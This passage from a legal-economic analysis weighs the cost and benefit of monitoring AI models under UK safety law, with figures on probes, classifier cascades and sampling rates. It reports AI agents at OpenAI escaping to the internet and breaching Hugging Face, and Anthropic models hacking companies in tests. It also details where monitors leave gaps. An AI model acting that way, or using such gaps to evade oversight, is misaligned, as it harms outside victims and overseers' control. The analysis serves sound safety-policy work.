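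Other warnings did reach people. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, a separate cybersecurity tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another alert on July 19 started an investigation, which linked OpenAI's agents to the breach a day later.

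OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the gap in coverage mattered. But the company had used its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how good they are. Since staff had let the evaluation continue after the June alert, an earlier page would not necessarily have stopped the breach.

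OpenAI switched off some protections because it was trying to measure the most its models could do, and a classifier that blocked dangerous answers would have spoiled the measurement. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts staff, because it can leave the test result unchanged.

This breach harmed data and computer systems, which the 1974 Act does not protect for their own sake. An attack on a hospital's systems could be different, because it might injure patients. The breach also cost OpenAI money. Experts estimated that the computing power for its investigation cost between $4 million and $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The chance of avoiding such a bill lowers the net cost of a monitor.

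### OpenAI's monitoring since August 2026

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and on August 18 it described a new monitoring system. Activation probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, check every token (a word or part of a word) the model generates. When a probe flags something suspicious, the case goes to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. They examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

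OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detected it, even if everyone met the targets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, the company is working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically when paged staff do not respond.

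The coverage rule makes monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyberattack capabilities, the rule covers every use with tools, including ordinary use by staff. The rule does not cover models weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, or models that only produce text. According to the technical report, the broader goal is to eventually cover all work in which a model has tools.

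OpenAI put the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run models rather than train them. The figure varies considerably between types of work and is much higher than the roughly 1% that the least compute-intensive monitors need.

The 20% is a share of the computing bill for the work OpenAI monitors, not of its whole computing bill. If the monitored work made up a tenth of all its inference, monitoring would add 2% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors. A spokesperson said that the cost related to internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers.

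OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The *Safety overview* (2026) published with the release says that OpenAI monitors all external use of the model for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the model's developers and users intend. The company said only that this monitoring used "significant" compute and gave no percentage for this traffic, so the earlier 20% is at best a rough guide.

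The monitors on customer use can stop a task without waiting for a person. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action before the model continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task simply stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

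The internal system soon had a serious failure. On September 20 an agent under test sent queries to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for a second time. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, five times the limit staff are given for clearing an alert. A provider that takes credit for the harm a monitor prevents should therefore test every step from the first flag to the shutdown.

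### What Anthropic and other companies cover

Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of its models. In a February 2026 risk report, it listed automatic monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, and checks on proposed changes to its software. The monitoring of Claude Code was "offline", meaning it examined actions after the agent had taken them. An offline monitor can help staff find and repair damage, but it cannot block the first harmful action.

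A second risk report followed in August, and a blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the share of each type of internal traffic that Anthropic monitors. The company checks some types in full and samples others at 25%, 5% or 0.2%. It samples traffic outside the named categories inconsistently, at a rate of 0.02%, or one exchange in 5,000. About half of the tokens from agents pass at some point through a monitor that reads both the prompt and the answer. A further stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to researchers.

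A low sampling rate is less of a problem for long tasks than for short ones. If a monitor picks exchanges independently at a rate of 5%, it has a 92% chance of checking at least one exchange in a task that contains fifty. At a rate of 0.02%, the chance is 1%. The monitor may still miss harm in a task it samples if the exchanges it checks show no sign of that harm.

Anthropic has also had gaps in its safeguards. It ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In July 2026 it said that its models had hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring and classifiers used on its public versions. It nonetheless argued in August that it did not need to slow development while its safeguards held.

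Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told journalists in September that models inside AI companies often run without safeguards, and that this was "potentially a factor" in recent incidents (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He did not point to a specific case, but the two companies' statements support him, since OpenAI also said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

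Much less is public about other developers. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be the only companies that had published anything about offline monitoring of their own agents. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposes automated monitoring of the written reasoning of future models that reason well enough to undermine human control, but gives no coverage figure.

### Whether any of this is good practice

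OpenAI's rule that it must monitor all tool use by its strongest models is one company's policy, so an HSE inspector following HSE's guidance would not enforce it against a competitor. OpenAI could relax the rule without falling below good practice, although it might break a promise to customers or regulators.

The practices that OpenAI and Anthropic share are less demanding. Both run automated monitors on their internal coding agents and have people review the worst cases, and both normally run classifiers on their public products to catch dangerous requests. An inspector could reasonably ask a provider that does nothing of this kind to explain why. But two companies are too few to establish what is normal across the industry, and their coverage of internal use ranges from every token to one exchange in 5,000, so a provider could not work out from their shared practice how much to monitor.

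Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told *Fortune* that keeping close tabs on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring", as Forlini reported. He was speaking as the victim of a breach, and one executive's opinion cannot establish a standard, but the UK government gives similar advice. Its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) tells operators to log what their systems and users do, and recommends that they analyse the logs for security breaches and unexpected behaviour. HSE can recognise guidance from other departments, so the code is probably the closest thing to a written British standard, though it does not specify a type of monitor, a level of coverage or a response time.

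OpenAI's system would meet some of HSE's conditions for recognition, because the company has put it in writing and said which models and activities it covers. But HSE would also want evidence of how well the monitors work and a comparison of the cost with the harm prevented. OpenAI has published no such comparison, and it reported that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because HSE prefers hazards to be controlled at source, a monitor could not replace secure isolation of a dangerous model, and HSE would probably favour a reliable automatic shutdown over a rule that depends on staff answering a page.

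For a new technology with no relevant good practice, HSE tells duty-holders to follow existing good practice where it applies and then compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. A provider in Britain should therefore log and review its agents' activity now and calculate whether it must do more. It should also record which companies' practices it looked at and when, because a court may later ask what it knew.

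### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has gone furthest towards a written standard. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. The Code works rather like a British Approved Code of Practice. Until formal European standards exist, a provider can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act. A provider that does not follow it must show that it complies by other adequate means.

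The Code requires signatories to adopt appropriate safety measures that can withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. Its examples include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. Because monitoring is only an example, a signatory could argue that other measures made a particular monitor unnecessary, and the Code sets no minimum coverage that would settle the argument.

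It may also do little about models that a company never releases. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the internal research model that carried out most of the breach. The most serious known gaps in monitoring have been in internal tests, so a standard limited to models on the market would miss them.

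The Code does not bind anyone in Britain. But HSE can recognise standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which usually become British Standards. If those bodies wrote a specific monitoring requirement into a standard for AI, that requirement could become good practice in Britain without new legislation.

### Safety frameworks and independent ratings

Most leading developers publish a safety framework stating what they will do as their models become more dangerous. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found that they share several elements, including capability thresholds and protections against theft of the model. These elements could form the basis of an industry standard, but each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and can amend its framework.

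OpenAI set out its new coverage rule in a blog post and said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and release. If OpenAI added the rule to that framework, California's SB 53 would require OpenAI, but not its competitors, to follow it.

Independent ratings are a poor substitute for a standard. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, and no company scored above a C+ overall in the December 2025 edition. The overall grade covers many subjects, from governance to information sharing, so a company could improve it without monitoring more traffic. Low grades across the industry support HSE's warning that common practice may fall short, but they don't show which precaution is missing.

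### The White House Accord

The next document to watch is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Despite its name, it covers AI generally. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

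If those standards cover monitoring, they could do more than the EU Code to close the gap in internal tests. Six large companies would also have committed to one text, which is much stronger evidence of common practice than the separate policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. HSE could take the text into account, but the American commitments would become British good practice only once HSE judged that they satisfied British law. Lawyers in American negligence cases could also cite the text.

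The effect of the standards will depend on how specific they are. An auditor could check compliance with a requirement to monitor all tool use by the most capable models and to prove regularly that the shutdown works, but a requirement for "appropriate" monitoring would leave each company to decide its own coverage, as the EU Code does now.

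## Working out what monitoring costs in compute

No regulator has yet accepted a particular AI monitor as good practice, so a provider in Britain has to compare the cost of a monitor with the harm it would prevent. Some of the cost is fixed, such as engineers' time building the monitor. Much of the rest is the computing power used on every exchange (a user's message and the model's answer) that the monitor reads. Monitoring methods have improved so much since early 2025 that a provider relying on old estimates could overstate this running cost more than twentyfold.

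### Costs that count

HSE lets a duty-holder count the costs of installing, operating and maintaining a measure, and of training staff. The duty-holder can also count business losses from a shutdown made solely to install the measure. If those losses are a major reason for rejecting the measure, the duty-holder should show that installing it during planned downtime would not change the result. AI providers replace their models every few months and could often add a monitor at the same time, which means few of them could claim large losses from downtime.

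HSE counts only necessary costs, which excludes "gold plating or deluxe measures". If a small model would catch as much harm as a large one, the provider has to use the small model's cost in its calculation, even if it would rather run the large one. The costs must also relate to safety, so a provider that keeps logs partly for billing customers can't count the full cost of its logging system as a monitoring cost.

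Only the duty-holder's own costs count, and its ability to pay makes no difference. If monitoring makes customers wait an extra second for an answer, the provider can count the delay as a cost only if it loses business as a result.

HSE also distinguishes lost production from deferred production. An oil company that stops pumping while it works on a platform can sell the oil later, so it can count little more than the interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs. An AI provider that delays a release to fit a monitor has a better case for counting lost sales, because models lose their value quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks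 of its launch period, mostly to newer models from rivals. A provider that releases a model two weeks late may never recover the sales it missed in that time, but it would have to show that the monitor caused the delay.

### Savings from a breach that does not happen

A duty-holder must subtract savings, including damage avoided, from the cost of a safety measure. In a presentation on ALARP, Bampton (2025) calls the remaining cost the "net sacrifice" and compares it with the benefits of reducing the risk, which include lower costs for the emergency services. A provider therefore subtracts its own savings from the cost of a monitor and counts the ambulance service's savings as a benefit.

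Whether a saving reduces the cost or adds to the benefit can decide a case, because the disproportion factor applies only to benefits. Suppose a monitor costs £3 million, prevents £1 million of harm and saves someone £900,000, and the disproportion factor is 2. If the provider receives the saving, the net cost is £2.1 million and the ratio of cost to benefit is 2.1, so the provider can leave the monitor out. If the emergency services receive it, the benefit is £1.9 million and the ratio falls to about 1.6, so the provider must use the monitor.

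OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is an example of a cost that a provider might avoid. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that the company had used 3 million GPU hours on it by early August. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour. OpenAI's staff had AI agents search more than 7 billion logs. Experts valued this work at $4 million to $15 million, depending on which chips OpenAI used, and around $7 million seemed likely.

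A provider can deduct only the expected saving from the cost of a monitor, not the whole $7 million, because the computation comes before any accident. If monitoring would cut the yearly chance of such a breach from 15% to 5%, the expected saving is a tenth of $7 million, or $700,000 a year.

OpenAI may not have spent anything extra, because it could have used chips already budgeted for research. That would still be a loss if the research suffered, and one of its engineers said at the time that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". A provider whose chips would otherwise have been idle could claim a much smaller saving.

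Claims by victims are harder to include. In July 2026 Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the full records of what the agents had done, and OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. A demand like this becomes a cost only when someone has to pay it, but a provider could reasonably include the compensation it expects to pay for damaged data or systems, multiplied by the probability of a breach. Deducting compensation for physical injuries as well would arguably count those injuries twice, because they already appear among the harms prevented.

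A provider's largest loss from a breach may be to its reputation, share price or market share. HSE does not require a duty-holder to consider these, although it recognises that they often influence decisions to invest in safer technology. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when the breach happened, and Forlini thought the company's handling of the controversy would probably affect the opening price. For a company of that size, even a small fall could cost far more than $7 million. Managers may therefore have good commercial reasons to run a monitor that the legal calculation would let them omit.

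### Putting a price on computing power

Only the duty-holder's own costs count, so a provider should normally value the monitor's computing power at what it costs the company, which may be much less than customers pay. Forlini cites a report from December 2025 that OpenAI made a margin of 70% on its computing. At that margin, a monitor that would cost $1 million at customers' prices costs the company about $300,000.

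The higher figure could be right if the provider has no spare chips. Lost production counts, so a provider that turns customers away because its monitors are using the chips can include the lost sales. It can't then add the cost of the same chips, which it would have paid for anyway.

List prices are still useful for comparing the cost of a monitor with that of the model it monitors. *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) gives Anthropic's prices per million tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, costs $8 for input and $40 for output. The much smaller Haiku 5.5 costs $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output when processing long texts.

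Suppose Fable reads 150,000 tokens and writes 50,000 in one long task, at a cost of $3.20. A monitor has to read all 200,000 tokens but may write only a short verdict of, say, 1,000. Using Haiku as the monitor would cost about 10 cents, an overhead of 3%. Using a second copy of Fable would cost $1.64, or 51%. A monitor as large as the model doesn't have to double the bill, because reading is cheaper than writing, but it could if it reasoned at length before each verdict.

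Specialised monitors can be cheaper still. *AgentDoG2* (2026) presents small models trained to judge the behaviour of AI agents. It prices one of them at $0.02 per million tokens read, based on the list price of the underlying open model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. With the same mix of reading and writing as in the Fable example, this monitor would add about 0.5% to the cost of using Sol.

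In these examples, the monitor reads everything once. A monitor that checks an agent after every action must also consider the earlier actions each time, so it can end up reading the same text many times during a long task. Providers can reduce the cost by storing the results of processing text the first time the monitor reads it. Anthropic charges customers a twentieth of its normal price for reading text stored this way.

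### How Anthropic cut the overhead from 23% to about 1%

Anthropic's published measurements of successive versions of one monitor show where the compute savings came from. The monitor uses "constitutional" classifiers to screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name comes from a written set of rules on allowed and forbidden content, which the company uses to generate training examples.

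Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announced the first generation of these classifiers in February 2025. An early prototype had refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing by about 23%, which the company called a moderate increase. This is close to Anthropic's separate estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

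*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described three further versions. The first-generation design had one classifier for users' messages and a smaller one for the model's answers. The company replaced them with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the message that prompted it. This caught more but used 50% more compute, because the larger classifier now read the answers too.

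The next version was a cascade, in which a small classifier read all the traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a classifier three times its size. In the final version, an activation probe replaced the small classifier and passed on 5.5% of the traffic. The larger classifier then scored those exchanges, and the system combined its score with the probe's.

The table shows the computing cost of each version relative to the first-generation design. The overhead column multiplies those relative costs by 23%.

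| Version | Relative compute | Approximate overhead | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 23% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35% | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 6.4% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as about 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. Starting from the original overhead, the calculation is

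23% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%.

This is an inference across several systems, because the versions guarded different Claude models and the overhead depends on how much computing the guarded model uses. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Opus was one of Anthropic's larger models. The same classifier would use a higher percentage of the computing a smaller model needs, so a provider can't assume the 1% applies to its own model.

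The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that the first-generation design refused when Cunningham and colleagues assessed it again. Anthropic's comparison uses the original figure of 0.38%, which gives a drop of 87%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. At a million requests a day, 0.05% is 500 refusals, and the provider has to estimate how much business it loses from them.

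Those 500 refusals are also a projection, because Anthropic measured the final system in December 2025 by running it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recording what it would have refused. The 1% covers only one group of dangers in conversations, whereas OpenAI's roughly 20% overhead includes automated investigations of what agents have done.

### The cascade formula with Anthropic's numbers

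In Anthropic's two-classifier cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second (so *a* is a third of *b*) and passed on 10% of the traffic (*p*). If *b* is 1, the overhead formula *a* + *pb* gives

0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433.

The cascade should therefore use 43% as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or 77% of the total, even though it uses less compute per output than the larger one.

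The largest savings are in the first stage. If engineers halved the traffic it passes on, from 10% to 5%, monitoring would use only 12% less compute. If the first stage needed no compute, monitoring would use 77% less. Using an activation probe as the first stage comes close to that. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for a Google model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

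With a probe as the first stage, *a* is almost zero and *p* is 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055. This is 7.9 times less than 0.433, close to the roughly eightfold reduction Anthropic measured. Another provider could therefore use the formula to estimate how much compute monitoring with a probe would take before building one.

The formula is less accurate for the earlier step. It predicts that the two-classifier cascade would reduce compute by a factor of 2.3 compared with its larger classifier alone, but the published figures imply a factor of only 1.8. The 10% and the one-third are approximate, and the flagged exchanges may have been longer than average. The figures also show that most of the reduction at that step came from moving to a newer model and running it more efficiently, which had already cut the larger classifier's compute by a factor of three.

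Test results can also exaggerate the saving. On a fixed set of test exchanges, a probe combined with a classifier did better than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computing power. On real traffic, the final system passed 5.5% of exchanges on to the classifier, so by the formula it used about an eighteenth of the computing power of the classifier alone. A provider should therefore measure *p* on its own customers' traffic.

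The formula leaves out fixed costs. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat Anthropic's final system, and engineers usually have to refit a probe for each new model. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop serving a model after sixteen months, so the provider has to recover the cost of the probe within that time. If development costs £500,000 and the model handles a billion exchanges, the fixed cost is 0.05 pence per exchange. With 10 million exchanges, it is 5 pence. A small provider can't argue that it lacks the money, but it can legitimately show that its monitor costs more for each harm prevented.

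### Probes at Google DeepMind and in academic tests

Google DeepMind's results suggest that the savings are not specific to Anthropic's models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that using a model as capable as the one being monitored to check every exchange could double the cost of the service. Their best probes made fewer errors than language models on the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

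Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models, did better still. This system accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very high or very low and asks Flash only about the cases in between, whereas Anthropic's probe has one threshold and passes on everything above it. One version of the combined system had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Another, which asked Flash about 8% of cases, made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash on its own, though the margins of error were wide. If all cases were equally long, the first version would be asking Flash about 2% of them, and the second would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash for every case. A provider can therefore choose a version by weighing accuracy against cost.

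Training a probe can take significant compute even when running it takes almost none. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long texts took over ten times as much compute as training on short ones, so they designed new probes that learned from short texts and still worked on long ones. Google DeepMind used the findings when it introduced probes in the public versions of Gemini. The tests covered only what users asked, so a provider that also wants to check answers or agents' actions would need to do further work and make a separate estimate.

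Each of these systems checks for one kind of danger, but a provider may need to check for many. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) tested how much compute use rises with the number of monitors. Its system picks out a few features of a model's activations, which people can often describe in words, and combines them in a simple logical rule. For example, a rule might flag text if either of two features is present and a third is absent. The average rule used fewer than four features.

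With 1,000 of these monitors running at once, the model still processed text at 97% to 98% of its normal speed. The provider would need 2% to 3% more hardware to serve the same traffic, or about 0.003% per monitor, so compute would hardly ever be a reason to leave out a monitor.

The rules' accuracy might be a problem. Across 24 tasks on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, they were right 80% of the time on average, and the best conventional probes did better. A monitor that is wrong in one case out of five could serve only as the first stage of a cascade. It might then pass so many harmless cases to the second stage that *pb* accounted for the largest share of the compute. The 2% to 3% therefore covers only running the rules, and a provider would still have to add the compute for checking what they flag.

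### Cheaper methods and cheaper models

Replacing a classifier with a probe reduces the computing power the monitor uses relative to the model it monitors, so the overhead percentage falls. A monitor can also get cheaper because the price of running models falls in general, but this may reduce both costs equally and leave the percentage unchanged.

Estimates of how fast prices are falling depend on what they measure. Zhang and colleagues compared three measures on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. The quality-adjusted price, the price of running a model of fixed ability, fell by 71% a year, while the average price buyers paid fell by 17% a year. The prices of models already on sale fell by 14% a year if all models count equally, but rose by about 11% if the most heavily used models count for more.

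All three can be true because prices fall mainly when new models arrive. Developers rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. Instead, they release more capable models at similar prices, and buyers switch to them. Buyers get much of the gain as better models rather than lower bills, so the average price they pay for a given amount of text falls slowly.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the quality-adjusted price fell more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 59%. The price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu also could not establish that the price of completing a whole task had fallen, partly because the available data on each model's token use came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

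The two studies cover different periods and weigh models differently. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to heavily used models and include 2024. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found a break in the trend that year, as Chinese developers entered the market at very low prices. Zhu uses only list prices and calls the 40% a conservative estimate. The lack of any fall in early 2026 is a good reason not to assume that 71% will continue over the next year or two.

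Some older estimates are much higher. Zhu's literature review includes findings that the cost of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and in one case by up to 900 times. Those studies track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a test. They are a reasonable guide for a provider whose monitor only has to be good enough for one task, because the provider can keep switching to the cheapest model that passes. But a score on a public test does not show that a model would make a good monitor.

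### What falling prices do to the monitoring bill

If most of the fall in price comes from new models, a provider that keeps the same monitor for two years will save very little. To benefit, it has to replace the monitor and test the new one. HSE's rule on necessary costs makes this work hard to avoid. Once a cheaper model can do the job equally well, the extra cost of the old monitor is no longer necessary, and the provider should not use it to show that monitoring is too expensive.

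If a model costs $10,000 to run for a million exchanges and its monitor costs $1,000, the overhead is 10%. The effect of a price drop on this overhead depends on whether it applies to the model, the monitor or both.

| After one year | Model | Monitor | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider replaces neither, and prices stay the same | $10,000 | $1,000 | 10% |
| Both fall by 71% | $2,900 | $290 | 10% |
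| Model falls by 17%, monitor by 71% | $8,300 | $290 | 3.5% |
| Both fall by 17% | $8,300 | $830 | 10% |

When both costs fall by 71%, the provider saves $710 on monitoring for every million exchanges, but a report that gave only the percentage overhead would show no change. The provider therefore needs to record the cost per exchange as well as the percentage. The legal test uses money, so the monitor may be easier to justify than it was a year earlier even if the overhead is still 10%.

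In the third row, customers move to stronger models while a monitor of fixed ability remains good enough. Some evidence supports this pattern. Du found that the prices of the cheapest group of models halved every 1.1 years, while the prices of the most expensive group showed no steady trend. Most monitors are small models and most of the worry is about large ones, so the overhead should tend to fall. Du's evidence is rough, however, because the trend explains only about a fifth of the variation in the cheap models' prices, and the groups depend partly on price, so a model can change groups just by becoming cheaper.

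*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of language models, estimates that a model as capable as a leading model from two to twelve months ago now costs about 20% of a leading model's price. Its main example is GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model that OpenAI sold at a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, the company's leading model eleven weeks earlier. Luna did better than GPT-5.5 on 9 of the 23 tests that OpenAI reported for both models and worse on 14.

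Luna is worse than the older GPT-5.5 at recalling details from long texts, scoring 41% against 82% on one test. A monitor that reads the record of an agent's work may have to connect an early action with one many thousands of tokens later, so Luna might miss harm that GPT-5.5 would catch. A provider that used Luna's price to estimate the cost of a monitor as good as GPT-5.5 would get too low a figure.

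The last row of the table assumes that a stronger model needs a stronger monitor. The provider then has to use the gains from better technology to keep up, as its customers do, so the overhead stays at 10%. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a provider should not assume that last year's monitor will still be good enough for its next model.

Total spending on monitoring can rise even when each exchange becomes cheaper to check. If the cost per exchange falls by 71%, the monitoring bill still rises once traffic exceeds about three and a half times its earlier level. If the cost falls by 17%, traffic growth of just over 20% is enough. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. OpenRouter is a single marketplace that started small, and few providers will grow as quickly. A provider that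 did would see its monitoring bill rise about tenfold in a year, even if its cost per exchange fell by 71%.

A provider could not use that increase alone to argue that monitoring had become disproportionate, because the monitor would be checking 35 times as many exchanges and would probably be preventing more harm. The costs and benefits have to cover the same traffic over the same period.

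## Estimating the harm prevented and the cost of false alarms

The cost of running a monitor is only one side of the legal test. The other side is the harm the monitor prevents, which is the product of four factors:

benefit = expected harm × coverage × detection rate × share of detections acted on in time.

Expected harm here means the harm a provider would expect in a year without the monitor but with all its other safeguards running. Suppose it is £10 million. A monitor that covers 80% of the harm, detects 90% of what it covers and leads to timely action half the time prevents

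£10 million × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = £3.6 million.

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would add £360,000 to the benefit, while raising the share of detections acted on in time from 50% to 90% would add £2.88 million. A provider that works only on its monitor's accuracy may therefore be neglecting a cheaper improvement.

### Published models of misuse risk

Expected harm is the hardest factor to estimate, and researchers usually break it into smaller quantities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) does this for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. These novices have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

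In this model, experts estimate how many people a year will make a serious attempt, how long they will keep trying, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success would do. The developer then pays testers to get around its safeguards and measures how long they take. A novice who has to spend weeks evading safeguards needs longer to reach the same chance of success, so more novices give up before reaching it. The expected harm is the number of attempts times the average chance of success times the damage per success.

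Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and each success would kill 100 people. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success with an unmonitored assistant, 0.4% with a monitored one and 0.2% with no assistant. The expected deaths are then 20, 8 and 4 a year. Monitoring the assistant therefore prevents 12 expected deaths a year, which is the figure relevant to the legal test. Clymer and colleagues' model instead calculates the "uplift", the 4 additional deaths a year expected with the monitored assistant compared with no assistant.

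Clymer and colleagues describe their own model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI safety cases, including Clymer's earlier work, concentrate on the decision to release a model, whereas safety cases in other industries cover a system's whole life. This matters for monitoring because harm can occur before release, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A provider that counts only the harm its customers might cause would give no value to monitoring its own tests.

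*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine more detailed models for cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other attacks.

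AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine models. But the human experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates of the total increase could also be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates for the same attack. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. A provider can still use their list of factors and replace some of the guesses with counts of attempted misuse from its own logs.

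*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest published figure. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, would add about $68 billion a year to the worldwide cost of cybercrime. The estimate is proportional to a baseline of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime. That baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and this uncertainty alone means the estimate could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The other inputs are mostly the researchers' own assumptions. The estimate also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders, which could lower the total to about $31 billion if it offset three-quarters of the harm from the simplest attacks.

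Little of the $68 billion would count under the 1974 Act. About 73% of it comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, which mostly harm victims' finances rather than their health. A provider in Britain would have to identify the attacks that could injure people, such as those on hospitals, and the published total does not separate them.

For biological weapons, which matter far more under the Act, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a figure. They divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each. AI models mainly help with the stages that depend on information, while others depend on materials and laboratory skill. If an attacker already has a 50% chance of getting through the planning stage, even perfect help with planning can at most double the overall chance of success. But a provider can't put the figure at zero either.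 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that several developers say their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

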